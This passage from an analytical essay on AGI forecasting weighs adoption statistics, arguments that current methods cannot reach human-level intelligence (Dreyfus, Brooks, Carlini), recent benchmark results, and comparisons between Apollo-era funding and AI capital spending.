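The share fell slightly in the next survey, to 24.2%, but that is poor evidence of a plateau. From 19 October, the Census Bureau asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The proportion answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, perhaps because of the new name. Among firms that answered yes or no, yes answers rose from 27% to 28%.

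All these dates also assume that every firm will eventually use AI. If the ceiling is L instead of 100%, the quantity that follows a straight line is ln(f / (L − f)). With a ceiling of 50%, the same two figures put adoption at 45%, or 90% of the ceiling, in early 2030, and it rises little after that. At the end of 2027, adoption would be about 37% with the 100% ceiling and 34% with the 50% ceiling, and another change in the survey question could easily hide that gap. For the next six months, firms' own plans may be a better guide. TechInformed describes a check of such plans by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

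ChatGPT's user numbers are even harder to fit. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) gives 250 million weekly users in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. If the ceiling is the world's population of about 8 billion, b falls from 1.24 in the first year to 0.46 in the second, so the points don't lie on a straight line. They would with a ceiling of about 1.3 billion. But ChatGPT added the last 200 million users in two months, according to OpenAI's figures in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so that ceiling seems too low. Weekly users also don't measure ChatGPT's share of anything it is replacing, and only about one in twelve pays for it. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts the number of paying users at just over 100 million.

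### The case for slow diffusion, and software without roads

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades and reject the idea of sudden mass layoffs. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that people, organisations and laws change slowly and so limit the speed of adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around electricity, which took decades.

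Surveys support the view that most use of AI is still shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small businesses that had been through its training programme used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These businesses may not be typical.

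But AI software can spread through existing infrastructure. ChatGPT could reach 1.2 billion people in under four years because they already had phones and internet connections. OpenAI's "dots", agents introduced in September 2026, work inside a user's existing email and calendar and browse ordinary websites, much as early cars drove on roads laid for horses. AI may also help install itself. An agent more capable than dots could write the code that connects it to a company's old systems and teach the staff to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. This would shorten the technical part of the delay, but it would do less to shorten delays over permission and liability. Dots, for example, still need the user to confirm every payment.

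The survey results don't settle the disagreement, because they have two possible explanations. Firms may be slow to use a good tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, or the tool may not yet have been good enough, like the tractor of 1920. Executives were asked about a three-year period, and for part of it AI systems were much weaker than those of late 2026. Better evidence would come from jobs that AI already does at least as well as people and for less money, even after counting the cost of checking its work. If firms leave such jobs to people for ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the delay. Anthropic shifted coding to AI without such a delay, but few employers build the tool they are adopting.

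### Workers as horses

The horse analogy is also used to argue about what happens to people once machines can do their work. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance in production, as horses had after tractors arrived. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee responded in 2015 that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) replies to more recent versions of the argument, including Matthew Barnett's view that AGI could push wages below subsistence level. He argues that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, while AI's advantage over people will vary from task to task, which leaves people something to specialise in. He adds that new technology and equipment will make people more productive, whereas horses could not use the tractors that replaced them.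 He also expects people to own the AI systems and spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

Tabarrok's first point overstates the history, since early tractors could plough but could not work among growing crops. It may still be right about the degree of substitution. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate 5.5 for tractors and horses, and Tabarrok cites a figure just under 2 for more-skilled and less-skilled workers. Nobody knows the figure for people and AGI, and Tabarrok concedes that people could produce more and still earn less if the price of what they make falls far enough. Neither Leontief's prediction nor Tabarrok's reply helps predict when AGI will arrive, because both concern wages after it does.

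## Climbing a tree to reach the Moon: the argument that the present approach cannot get there

The petrol engine was the right kind of machine to replace horses and only had to become better and cheaper. Some critics of current AI doubt that language models are the right kind of machine for human-level intelligence. They accept that the models keep improving, but think this may be like climbing a tree to reach the Moon, which brings the climber closer but can't get them there.

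### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first step fallacy" for the belief that early success in AI shows the field is on its way to its final goal. He had seen the mistake in machine translation. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), quotes his account of the first year of that research, when people solved so many problems that a working system seemed "just around the corner". But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed".

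Suppose good translation requires solving 100 problems, of which 90 take a week each and 10 take ten years each. A team that starts with the easy ones will solve 90% of the problems in under two years and then have 100 years of work left.

Dreyfus saw early success followed by stalling in chess programs and problem solvers too. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology on AI, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress toward a flight to the Moon. He also compared AI with the real Moon project. In 1959, when a Moon flight was still science fiction, Bar-Hillel's best estimates put a reliable machine for reading print five years away. By 1965 the Moon project was well under way, but nobody expected a versatile print reader soon.

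In the better-known version of the joke, a monkey climbs the tree. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, cites a 2007 paper by Dreyfus for the line that "the first monkey that climbed a tree" was making progress towards the Moon. Writers often credit this version to Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. Stuart may also have contributed to the original, since Hubert thanks him for helpful suggestions in the 1965 paper.

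The argument has three premises:

1. Progress on a measure, such as height above the ground, can be real.
2. The measure can keep rising without the goal coming within reach.
3. Current AI is such a case.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that early success is weak evidence of eventual success. AGI could still be close, even if early success is a bad argument for it. A critic who says that the present approach will fail also needs the third premise, which has to be supported by evidence about AI rather than by the analogy.

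### What became of Dreyfus's own limits

Dreyfus asked whether progress in AI was like accelerating towards the speed of light, where each gain is harder than the last, or like climbing a tree to reach the Moon, where climbing cannot close the gap. He chose the tree because, he argued, people notice things at the edge of their attention, tell what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity, and no program for a digital computer could do the same. He therefore called some tasks totally intractable for digital computers, including translating natural language and recognizing varied and distorted patterns. He thought computers could make only a little progress in chess and Go.

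In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) answered that knowing a limit exists has no bearing on research unless one can say where it is. He also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity could do. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press.

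Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and Go, and they now routinely translate between languages, so Dreyfus put the limit in the wrong place. His criticism of the methods of 1965 held up better for translation than for chess. Computers beat the best human at chess in 1997 largely through the kind of search he had criticised, run on much faster hardware, which is consistent with Papert's question about capacity. Translation improved through neural networks, which learn from examples, unlike the programs of 1965. Dreyfus had quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's idea of a computer that works naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That describes a neural network fairly well, although neural networks run on the digital hardware Dreyfus thought unsuitable.

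In 1965 computer chess and machine translation had both stalled, and nobody could tell from this that chess mainly needed more computing power while translation needed a new method. *AI prediction case study 2*, a later assessment of Dreyfus's paper, concludes that computer scientists at the time should at least have accepted that some of his analysis might be correct. Today's sceptics could reasonably ask for the same, though their opponents could point out that many of the specific limits Dreyfus proposed turned out to be wrong.

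### Brooks and the depth of the gravity well

Brooks uses aircraft instead of a tree. He compares the AI research that began in 1956 to the development of balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the engine that finally had enough power for its weight to make aeroplanes possible. He thinks that even a hundred years of improving those aeroplanes would not get us to the Moon, which stands for human-level intelligence, because that requires rockets, which share some technology with aeroplanes but use different principles and equations.

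He adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how much effort the last step will take. If the Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. With four times the diameter, chemical rockets might never be enough.

The rocket equation shows how quickly the problem grows:

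launch mass / mass that reaches orbit = e^(v/u),

where v is the speed the rocket must gain and u is the speed of its exhaust. A low orbit around the Earth requires about 7.9 km/s, and the exhaust of a good chemical engine leaves at about 4.4 km/s. Ignoring air resistance and the other losses of a real launch, the rocket must weigh 6 times as much at launch as what reaches orbit. At constant density, orbital speed is proportional to a planet's diameter, so the ratio is 36 for an Earth of twice the diameter and about 1,300 for one of four times the diameter. The mass that reaches orbit includes engines and empty tanks, which leaves little or nothing for passengers.

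Brooks notes that two hundred years ago nobody could have made a convincing case that chemical rockets could or could not reach the Moon. The rocket equation and the energy of the fuels were both unknown. For AI, there is no accepted equation relating effort to intelligence, and no agreement on how far away human level is. So a forecaster who knows only how fast the models are improving cannot work out when they will reach that level.

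*AI is Racing Forward*, an essay that compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, gives a reason to think AI still has a long way to go. People mostly test AI on tasks that need little background and have clear right answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on. Similarly, a robot could win Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing without ever having faced an opponent or played with a teammate, so those wins would not show that it could win every event. The essay's examples of similar gaps in AI testing include running a class of eight-year-olds and writing a tightly plotted novel. One reader objected that several of the essay's examples concern access more than intelligence. For instance, an AI with a struggling team's emails and chat history might diagnose the trouble well.

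Brooks is confident that human-level intelligence will stay out of reach "for a long, long time", but that doesn't follow from his point about gravity. If nobody can estimate how deep the gravity well is, it might be shallow, and that uncertainty should make a forecaster less sure of a late date as well as an early one.

A reader of his post raised a different objection. There is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, but researchers may be able to build many useful systems on the way from current AI to human-level intelligence, learning something from each about the next. The reader suggested the synthesis of organic molecules as a better comparison. People once thought it required a vital force, but chemists then built more and more complex pieces of living things. Brooks's analogy doesn't rule out similar progress in AI, because he chose an all-or-nothing goal.

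### Carlini asks for a line in advance

Carlini's version of the story has a tower, a hot air balloon and a rocket. The balloon goes much higher than any tower, but only the rocket reaches the Moon. A balloon rises only while it weighs less than the air it displaces, so it has to stop where the air becomes too thin. Carlini used to think language models were like the balloon. He now thinks the comparison leaves something out, because language models have no known equivalent of the balloon's physical limit.

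In about 2021, it seemed obvious to Carlini himself that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, but models later did. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance a result that would change their mind, so that they can't propose a new limit each time models pass the old one. He suggests several candidates and gives the evidence he had against them in March 2025.

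| Proposed limit on language models | Evidence in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| They cannot generalise from a few examples | OpenAI's o3 solved ARC-AGI puzzles from fewer than four examples each, at great expense |
| They cannot do better than their training data | Models trained on the games of weaker chess players played better than any game they had seen |
| They can reason only a fixed number of steps ahead | Models can write out intermediate steps before they answer |
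| They cannot produce new knowledge | None, and he thinks this may be the last barrier |

He also offered to write a paper with any sceptic who could supply a set of problems that people find trivial and that the sceptic expected no model to solve in the near future. They would wait a year or two and look at the results. He gave the models a 70% chance of winning.

Carlini concedes that anyone who claims to be able to build a machine that does everything a person can do, only better, has to show that it is possible, and can't just challenge doubters to prove that it isn't. He also grants that the models may have overcome several obstacles and still face larger ones. He expects something fundamental to get in the way, though he has "no earthly idea" what. But a trend that has held while its inputs grew a millionfold is also evidence, and he isn't sure whether someone who expects it to hold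 for another factor of a thousand has more to explain than someone who expects it to break.

A forecaster can avoid that dispute by giving both possibilities a probability. It is still useful to ask sceptics to draw the line in advance, because they then have to turn a general doubt into a prediction. The line is hard to draw for Brooks's version, which says that the basic architecture of "our current AI" will not reach human level. He was probably writing in 2020, since his post mentions that 117 years had passed since the first powered flights. Today's models still use deep learning, but they also train on their own successful attempts at hard problems and reason at length before answering. Whether they are better aeroplanes or early rockets depends on how we define the basic architecture. If we class every success as a rocket after the fact, no result could show that Brooks was wrong.

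### Results since then

Generalising from a few examples no longer requires the great expense that was an objection to o3. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google's model scored 98% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles at 52 cents a task.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. A sceptic who had named these games as a limit in March would have had to reconsider within six months. The gap between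 the two scores also shows that a limit on "language models" is ambiguous, because the surrounding software can determine whether a system exceeds it.

AI's performance in mathematics improved almost as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43 between the two dates, but that cannot explain a rise of this size.

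The claim that models cannot produce new knowledge is harder to test. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is new or that mathematicians will care about it. OpenAI also warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are strong evidence against the prediction that no model would ever prove a new theorem. A sceptic could still argue that no model will have a truly original idea, because, as Carlini notes, most new results, including much human work, apply old ideas to different problems.

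How much these results should change a forecaster's mind depends on how likely they would be if the sceptics were right. Suppose she starts with even odds that the present approach can reach AGI. She thinks a model had a 60% chance of mastering the ARC-AGI-3 games by September if the approach can get there, and a 30% chance if it can't. The success then raises the odds to two to one in favour of the approach. If she thought success was equally likely either way, as someone might who believes the approach can master such games even if it can't reach AGI, the odds stay even. So the results are strong evidence against the specific limits people named, but much weaker evidence against the view that the approach will hit some unnamed limit later.

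Open-ended research tests more of what that view is about. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A run with a different model on one of the papers had a similar outcome. These results resemble Bar-Hillel's pattern, in which the tasks that are easy to specify come first and the few that remain are the hard ones. But the study covered only two papers, the models were older than GPT-6 Astra, and Carlini's distinction between "can not" and "currently do not" applies to failures like these.

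Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). High scores in mathematics don't refute him, because mathematics is only part of what people do and is unusually easy to check. Continued failure at research would prove him right only if there were reason to think the failures come from the design of language models and would persist after further training.

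### If AI needs a new paradigm, how long would that take?

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that the wait for AGI could be short even if LeCun is right. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, though not a language model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else. On either view, the wait depends on how often researchers make big enough discoveries.

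He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, the rule that, if nothing else is known, a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer appeared nine years before his essay, so the median wait for something equally important is nine years. For a discovery on the scale of deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it is sixteen. The rule also gives a 25% chance that the wait is less than a third of the median, or about three years for an advance like the transformer and five for one like deep learning. Many people who think language models are enough to reach AGI expect it on roughly that timescale.

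The same rule also gives a 23% chance that nothing as important as the transformer will arrive within 30 years, and a 35% chance that nothing as important as deep learning will. Alexander's argument works against someone who is certain that AGI is far away, but it gives no reason to be confident that AGI is near.

He considers the objection that the easy discoveries may already be gone. He answers that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to it, so he expects faster progress than Lindy's law implies.

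The landmarks on his own list don't look evenly spaced. If the first neural networks date from 1955, the gaps between entries are 12, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. The gaps also depend on which landmarks he chose. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, became widely known in 1986, and adding it would split the 43-year gap into 19 and 24. Recent entries may be closer together partly because people remember small recent steps better than small old ones.

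Even if discoveries arrive at random with a constant average rate, the choice of landmarks matters a lot because it sets the average gap, g, between them. The chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/g).

| Basis for the estimate | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the landmarks, 1955 to 2024 (average gap 13.8 years) | 20% | 30% | 52% |
| Landmarks from 2010 to 2024 (4.7 years) | 47% | 66% | 88% |
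| The gap from 1967 to deep learning (43 years) | 7% | 11% | 21% |
| Lindy's law, from the transformer | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Lindy's law, from deep learning | 16% | 24% | 38% |

Alexander's figures are close to those for the full list, so his estimate doesn't depend on his choice of rule, but it does depend on how big the next discovery has to be. Someone who thinks it only has to be as big as the small recent ones should expect it soon, while someone who thinks it has to be as big as deep learning could defend about a one-in-ten chance within five years, though that estimate would rest on a single gap.

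The calculation also assumes that one discovery is enough. *AI is Racing Forward* expects AI to need several breakthroughs before it can drive its own progress. With the average gap from the full list, the chance of at least one within five years is 30%, but the chance of at least two is only 5%, rising to 16% within ten years.

Alexander also argues that laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep giving better results. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try out existing proposals, and then progress will resume from where it stopped. He therefore thinks that extrapolating from present trends is the best way to forecast AI, whether or not language models alone will be enough.

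This argument assumes the laboratories will notice when they need something new. In the case Brooks describes, language models keep improving, as aeroplanes did, so nobody has a commercial reason to start work on the equivalent of the rocket. The argument also assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. Researchers had proposals in the 1970s too, but the next landmark on Alexander's list did not come until 2010.

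His argument about the delay between a discovery and its use is stronger. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but the field spent most of that time building up to large models. A laboratory that found a better method in 2030 could run it immediately on its existing computers, if the method suited them.

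## Apollo: rapid progress that ended when the money was cut

Rockets were the right kind of machine for reaching the Moon, and they carried people there in 1969. The landings stopped after 1972 because the American government no longer wanted to pay for them. Progress in AI could end the same way even if language models are a good route to AGI, because training them is expensive and funders could stop paying for it.

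### The budget peaked before the first landing

Congress agreed to fund the Apollo programme in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. The programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $98 billion in 2008 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The money paid for 17 missions, six of which landed on the Moon.

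The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* give NASA's share of federal spending from 1962 onward. In the table below, the 1958 and 1961 figures come from Carlini, and the 2025 figure comes from The Planetary Society's *NASA budget*.

| Year | NASA's share of federal spending | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0.1% | Foundation of NASA |
| 1961 | about 1% | Decision to fund Apollo |
| 1964 | 3.5% | |
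| 1966 | 4.4% | Peak |
| 1968 | 2.7% | |
| 1969 | 2.3% | First two landings |
| 1970 | 1.9% | Cancellation of three later landings |
| 1972 | 1.5% | Last landing |
| 1975 | 1.0% | |
| 2025 | about 0.35% | |

These shares exaggerate the cut a little, because other parts of the government were growing. Health and human services, for example, went from 4.2% of federal spending in 1966 to 8.9% in 1970. But NASA's budget also fell in dollars, from about $6 billion in 1966 to $3.3 billion in 1971. The 1966 figure is an estimate based on Apollo, which cost $3.0 billion that year, or 2.2% of federal spending, when NASA's share was 4.4%. The Congressional Research Service gives a lower NASA total for 1966, $4.5 billion, which doesn't match the official percentage, but even by that figure the budget fell by more than a quarter.

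On 4 January 1970, less than six months after the first landing, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, cancelled Apollo 20 because of budget cuts (NASA, *50 Years Ago*). The next month he presented a smaller budget to Congress and listed the "hard choices" behind it. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, he suspended production of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried crews to the Moon, and closed a new electronics research centre. In September he cancelled two more landings. *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, calls them Apollo 18 and 19, while NASA calls them 15 and 19, because Paine renumbered the remaining flights.

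NASA had been planning for much more. In September 1969 a task group advising President Nixon recommended a crewed mission to Mars as a long-term goal, but NASA then had no approved crewed flights beyond Apollo 20 and the Skylab space station. Nixon replied in March 1970 that space spending had to take its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities". The Planetary Society's *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (2014) treats this line as the core of American space policy ever since. According to Logsdon's *Lessons from the Past* (2018), Nixon also did not want space to appear to take money from programmes on Earth. His administration approved the space shuttle without any plan to send people beyond Earth orbit again.

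The claim in older essays that nobody has gone back to the Moon is now only partly true. In April 2026 the four astronauts of Artemis II flew around it without landing. They were the first people to travel there in more than half a century, and they went farther from Earth than anyone before them, according to NASA (2026). The next mission, Artemis III, will stay in Earth orbit in 2027 to practise docking with landers from two companies. NASA plans to land astronauts in 2028 with Artemis IV, which was still the assigned landing mission in November 2026. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) notes that outside experts doubt the date. China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030. If NASA keeps to 2028, the gap between crewed landings will be about 56 years.

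### Carlini's argument for a plateau

Carlini uses this history to explain how AI progress could stall, which he presents as one of two plausible futures.

1. An observer in the 1960s would have expected a Moon base and people on Mars.
2. That progress came from "brute force", meaning a rapid increase in spending.
3. The increase could not last, because Moon landings made no money and taxpayers eventually asked what they were getting.
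4. Language models have also improved through rapidly rising spending. The most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later.
5. So AI progress may stop when investors lose patience, perhaps before anyone finds out whether the next models would have reached AGI.

The first premise is right about what many people expected, including Nixon's task group. But Carlini also says that the observer could not have known the funding would be cut, and whether that is true depends on the year. In 1965 there was little sign of it. By 1968, NASA's share of spending had fallen for two years in a row, from 4.4% to 2.7%, although its most widely watched achievements were still to come. The budget would have been a better basis for a forecast than the flights.

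The lack of an approved successor was a better warning that the landings would end than the falling budget was. Developing a rocket costs more than flying it, and *Moonport* describes much of the later fall in Apollo's own budget as an expected slowdown in costs. For AI, the equivalent of having no successor would be laboratories finishing their current data centres and ordering no more.

NASA's spending could not keep growing as it had. Its share of federal spending rose 44-fold between 1958 and 1966, doubling about every 18 months, and at that rate would have reached 100% by about the end of 1972. Anyone could have predicted from these figures that the growth would stop, but not that the share would then fall by three-quarters. NASA could have kept flying to the Moon if its share had stayed at 4.4%. The landings ended because spending fell, so predicting that AI spending will stop growing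 is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will collapse.

### AI's spending and revenue

Apollo cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, adds up the capital spending that those four companies planned after their first-quarter results. If American GDP is roughly $32 trillion, the comparison is

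$725 billion / $32,000 billion = 2.3%,

or nearly six times Apollo's peak share. The total is probably higher by now, since Amazon has raised its own plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026).

The two percentages measure different things. Apollo's includes salaries and the cost of flying, while capital spending covers buildings and equipment but leaves out most wages and electricity. The $725 billion also includes data centres abroad and equipment used for online shops, advertising and ordinary cloud computing, but it omits what other companies spend. It is safe to say that the AI build-out is larger relative to the economy than Apollo was, but "six times" is only a rough guide.

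The growth in AI spending can't last either. The four companies' spending rose 77% from $410 billion in 2025. If it kept rising at that rate while GDP grew 5% a year, it would reach about 11% of GDP in 2029. So premise 4 holds for now, but anyone extending the AI trend into the 2030s needs to explain what will replace growth in spending.

AI differs most from Apollo in having many customers. Apollo's only customer was the government, which was buying prestige and a lead over the Soviet Union. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). The figures for 2026 are much less certain. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and its figure of nearly $70 billion is far above the roughly $40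 billion that The Business Times reported seven weeks earlier. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single unnamed source for its figure, which is for the end of July. None of these numbers is audited, and annualised revenue multiplies a short recent period up to a full year, so it can be much higher than what a company actually earns.

If both of the high figures are right, the two companies' combined sales are about $135 billion a year, or 19% of the four large companies' capital spending. If the equipment lasts five years, one year's purchases add $145 billion a year in depreciation, before electricity and staff costs. Much of the build-out is therefore still a bet on future sales, although the industry isn't necessarily losing money, because other companies also sell AI services and some of the equipment is used for other work. Premise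 3 thus applies to AI only in a weaker form. Investors may well lose patience, but the prospect of future sales gives them a reason to continue that taxpayers in 1970 lacked.

AI also has several sponsors, but this protects it less if the same events affect them all. Suppose there are five, and each has a one-in-five chance of pulling out in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five leave in the same year is about 1 in 3,000. If they all react to the same recession or disappointing model, it could be close to one in five. Carlini's two scenarios for a funding collapse are a recession and a public fed up with hype, and either would affect every sponsor at once.

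Another difference is that a funding cut ended Apollo but would probably only slow AI. Each landing used up a Saturn V, so once production stopped, the landings had to stop. A trained model can be copied and used for years, and cheaper chips and better training methods would still improve the next one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that higher spending multiplies the effective computing power for training by 1.8 a year, that better chips and methods together multiply it by 3, and that ability rises one step with every tenfold increase. Ability then rises by 0.73 steps a year. If spending stays flat, it still rises by 0.48 steps a year, and a one-off halving of the budget sets progress back by about eight months at that slower rate. The real loss would be larger if better methods also depend on expensive experiments, as they probably do.

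### The signs Carlini said to look for

In March 2025, Carlini thought there were already hints of a plateau. By his account, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was much more expensive than GPT-4 but only slightly better on nearly every benchmark. He also said Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus, the large model it had promised for late 2024. If a plateau was coming, he expected the next few years to bring more incremental models like GPT-4.5, and he expected further training after the initial run to add little. He also thought funding might run out within a year or two.

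Neither had happened by the autumn of 2026. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 and in research-level mathematics were much more than incremental. Much of the recent improvement came from the later stages of training, which he had thought might be a one-off trick. Spending was up 77% from the year before.

Carlini also said he would be much more sceptical that progress would stay exponential if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. He thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had already come close by training a model on its own successful attempts at hard problems.

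Large funding rounds are weaker evidence. He expected the next ones to run from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not the models improved much, so OpenAI's reported attempt in September 2026 to raise at least $30 billion fits both of his scenarios. He thought only rounds of hundreds of billions to trillions would require clear benefits to society and to investors. The four large companies' combined spending for 2026 is in that range, but they can draw on profits from advertising, retail and cloud computing, so they don't have to persuade outside investors to fund all of it.

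The good signs for AI in 2026 should reassure a forecaster more about 2027 than about 2030. NASA's prospects also looked good in 1966, but its share of federal spending fell by nearly a quarter the next year and by more than half within four years.

### Apollo as a model for a fast AI project

People also cite Apollo for the opposite purpose, as proof that a determined country can reach a very hard goal in eight years. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask when a similar effort would work for AGI, using Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as models. At its peak, each project cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to roughly $80 billion in 2020.

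Levin and Maas mainly argue that money helps only after the science is ready. The United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet divided the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, so nobody would have known what to buy. Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how many parts of a problem people can work on at the same time. Once that area is large enough for a huge project to finish the job within a few years, they say the field is on the "runway".

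Engineers could plan a Moon landing in 1961 because the physics was known, including the rocket equation, which was already decades old. Leaving low Earth orbit for the Moon requires a change in speed of about 3.1 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, a spacecraft must weigh about twice as much before the burn as after it (e^(3.1/4.4) ≈ 2). Engineers could make calculations like this for every stage of the trip before the rocket existed, and use the results to order engines and fuel tanks. They still faced hard problems, but they could tell how much work remained.

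Suppose the discoveries needed for AGI have been made and only ten years of engineering remain, which unlimited money could cut to three. If AGI first needs one more discovery, which will take ten years whatever anyone spends, the same money only cuts the wait from twenty years to thirteen.

Levin and Maas list six signs that a field is on the runway. The table shows how they apply to the Moon landing in 1961 and to AGI in 2026.

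| Sign | Moon landing, 1961 | AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sub-problems that together reach the goal | Yes: launch, flight, landing and return | No agreed list, or even an agreed definition |
| A known relation between resources and results | Yes, for the mass of the rocket | For some test scores, but not for AGI |
| Progress depends on capital more than on new ideas | Mostly | Disputed |
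| Several approaches that teams can try in parallel | Yes | Some, though the leading laboratories use similar methods |
| Fast feedback | Fairly, from test flights | Very fast for code and mathematics, slow for open-ended research |
| Key actors behave as if the goal is close | Yes | Many do |

The last row has changed most since 2020. Levin and Maas thought at the time that the field was probably not on the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although several technology companies could easily have afforded it. They also assumed that a project the size of the Manhattan Project would be beyond private companies. Four companies now plan to spend nine times Levin and Maas's figure of $80 billion in a single year. By the pair's reasoning, this is evidence that people with inside knowledge believe money can buy progress.

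Such people can be wrong. From 1983 to 1993, the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on what Levin and Maas regard as an early attempt at AGI, made with a very primitive understanding of what it would take. Companies may also build data centres to serve existing customers, without having any view about AGI. Their spending is better evidence that AI is useful than that AGI is near.

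Spending on Apollo's scale has also failed to produce Apollo's results. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States funded a programme to develop new energy technology. It averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 prices from 1975 to 1980, the same as Apollo, but most observers consider it less successful. The Congressional Research Service notes that Apollo had one clear goal, while energy research had several that sometimes conflicted, and that energy technology had to succeed in the market. AGI is more like energy in both respects. Energy research also shows that commercial demand can disappear. Oil prices fell sharply by 1986, and most of the programme's funding had dropped steadily through the decade.

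### Halts by choice

A country or company can stop a project because it can't pay for it, would rather spend the money on something else, or thinks continuing is dangerous. The United States could easily have afforded to spend another 0.4% of GDP on Apollo, though the program is often described as running out of money. People who predicted a Moon base were wrong mainly about politics, which is harder to extrapolate than rocketry.

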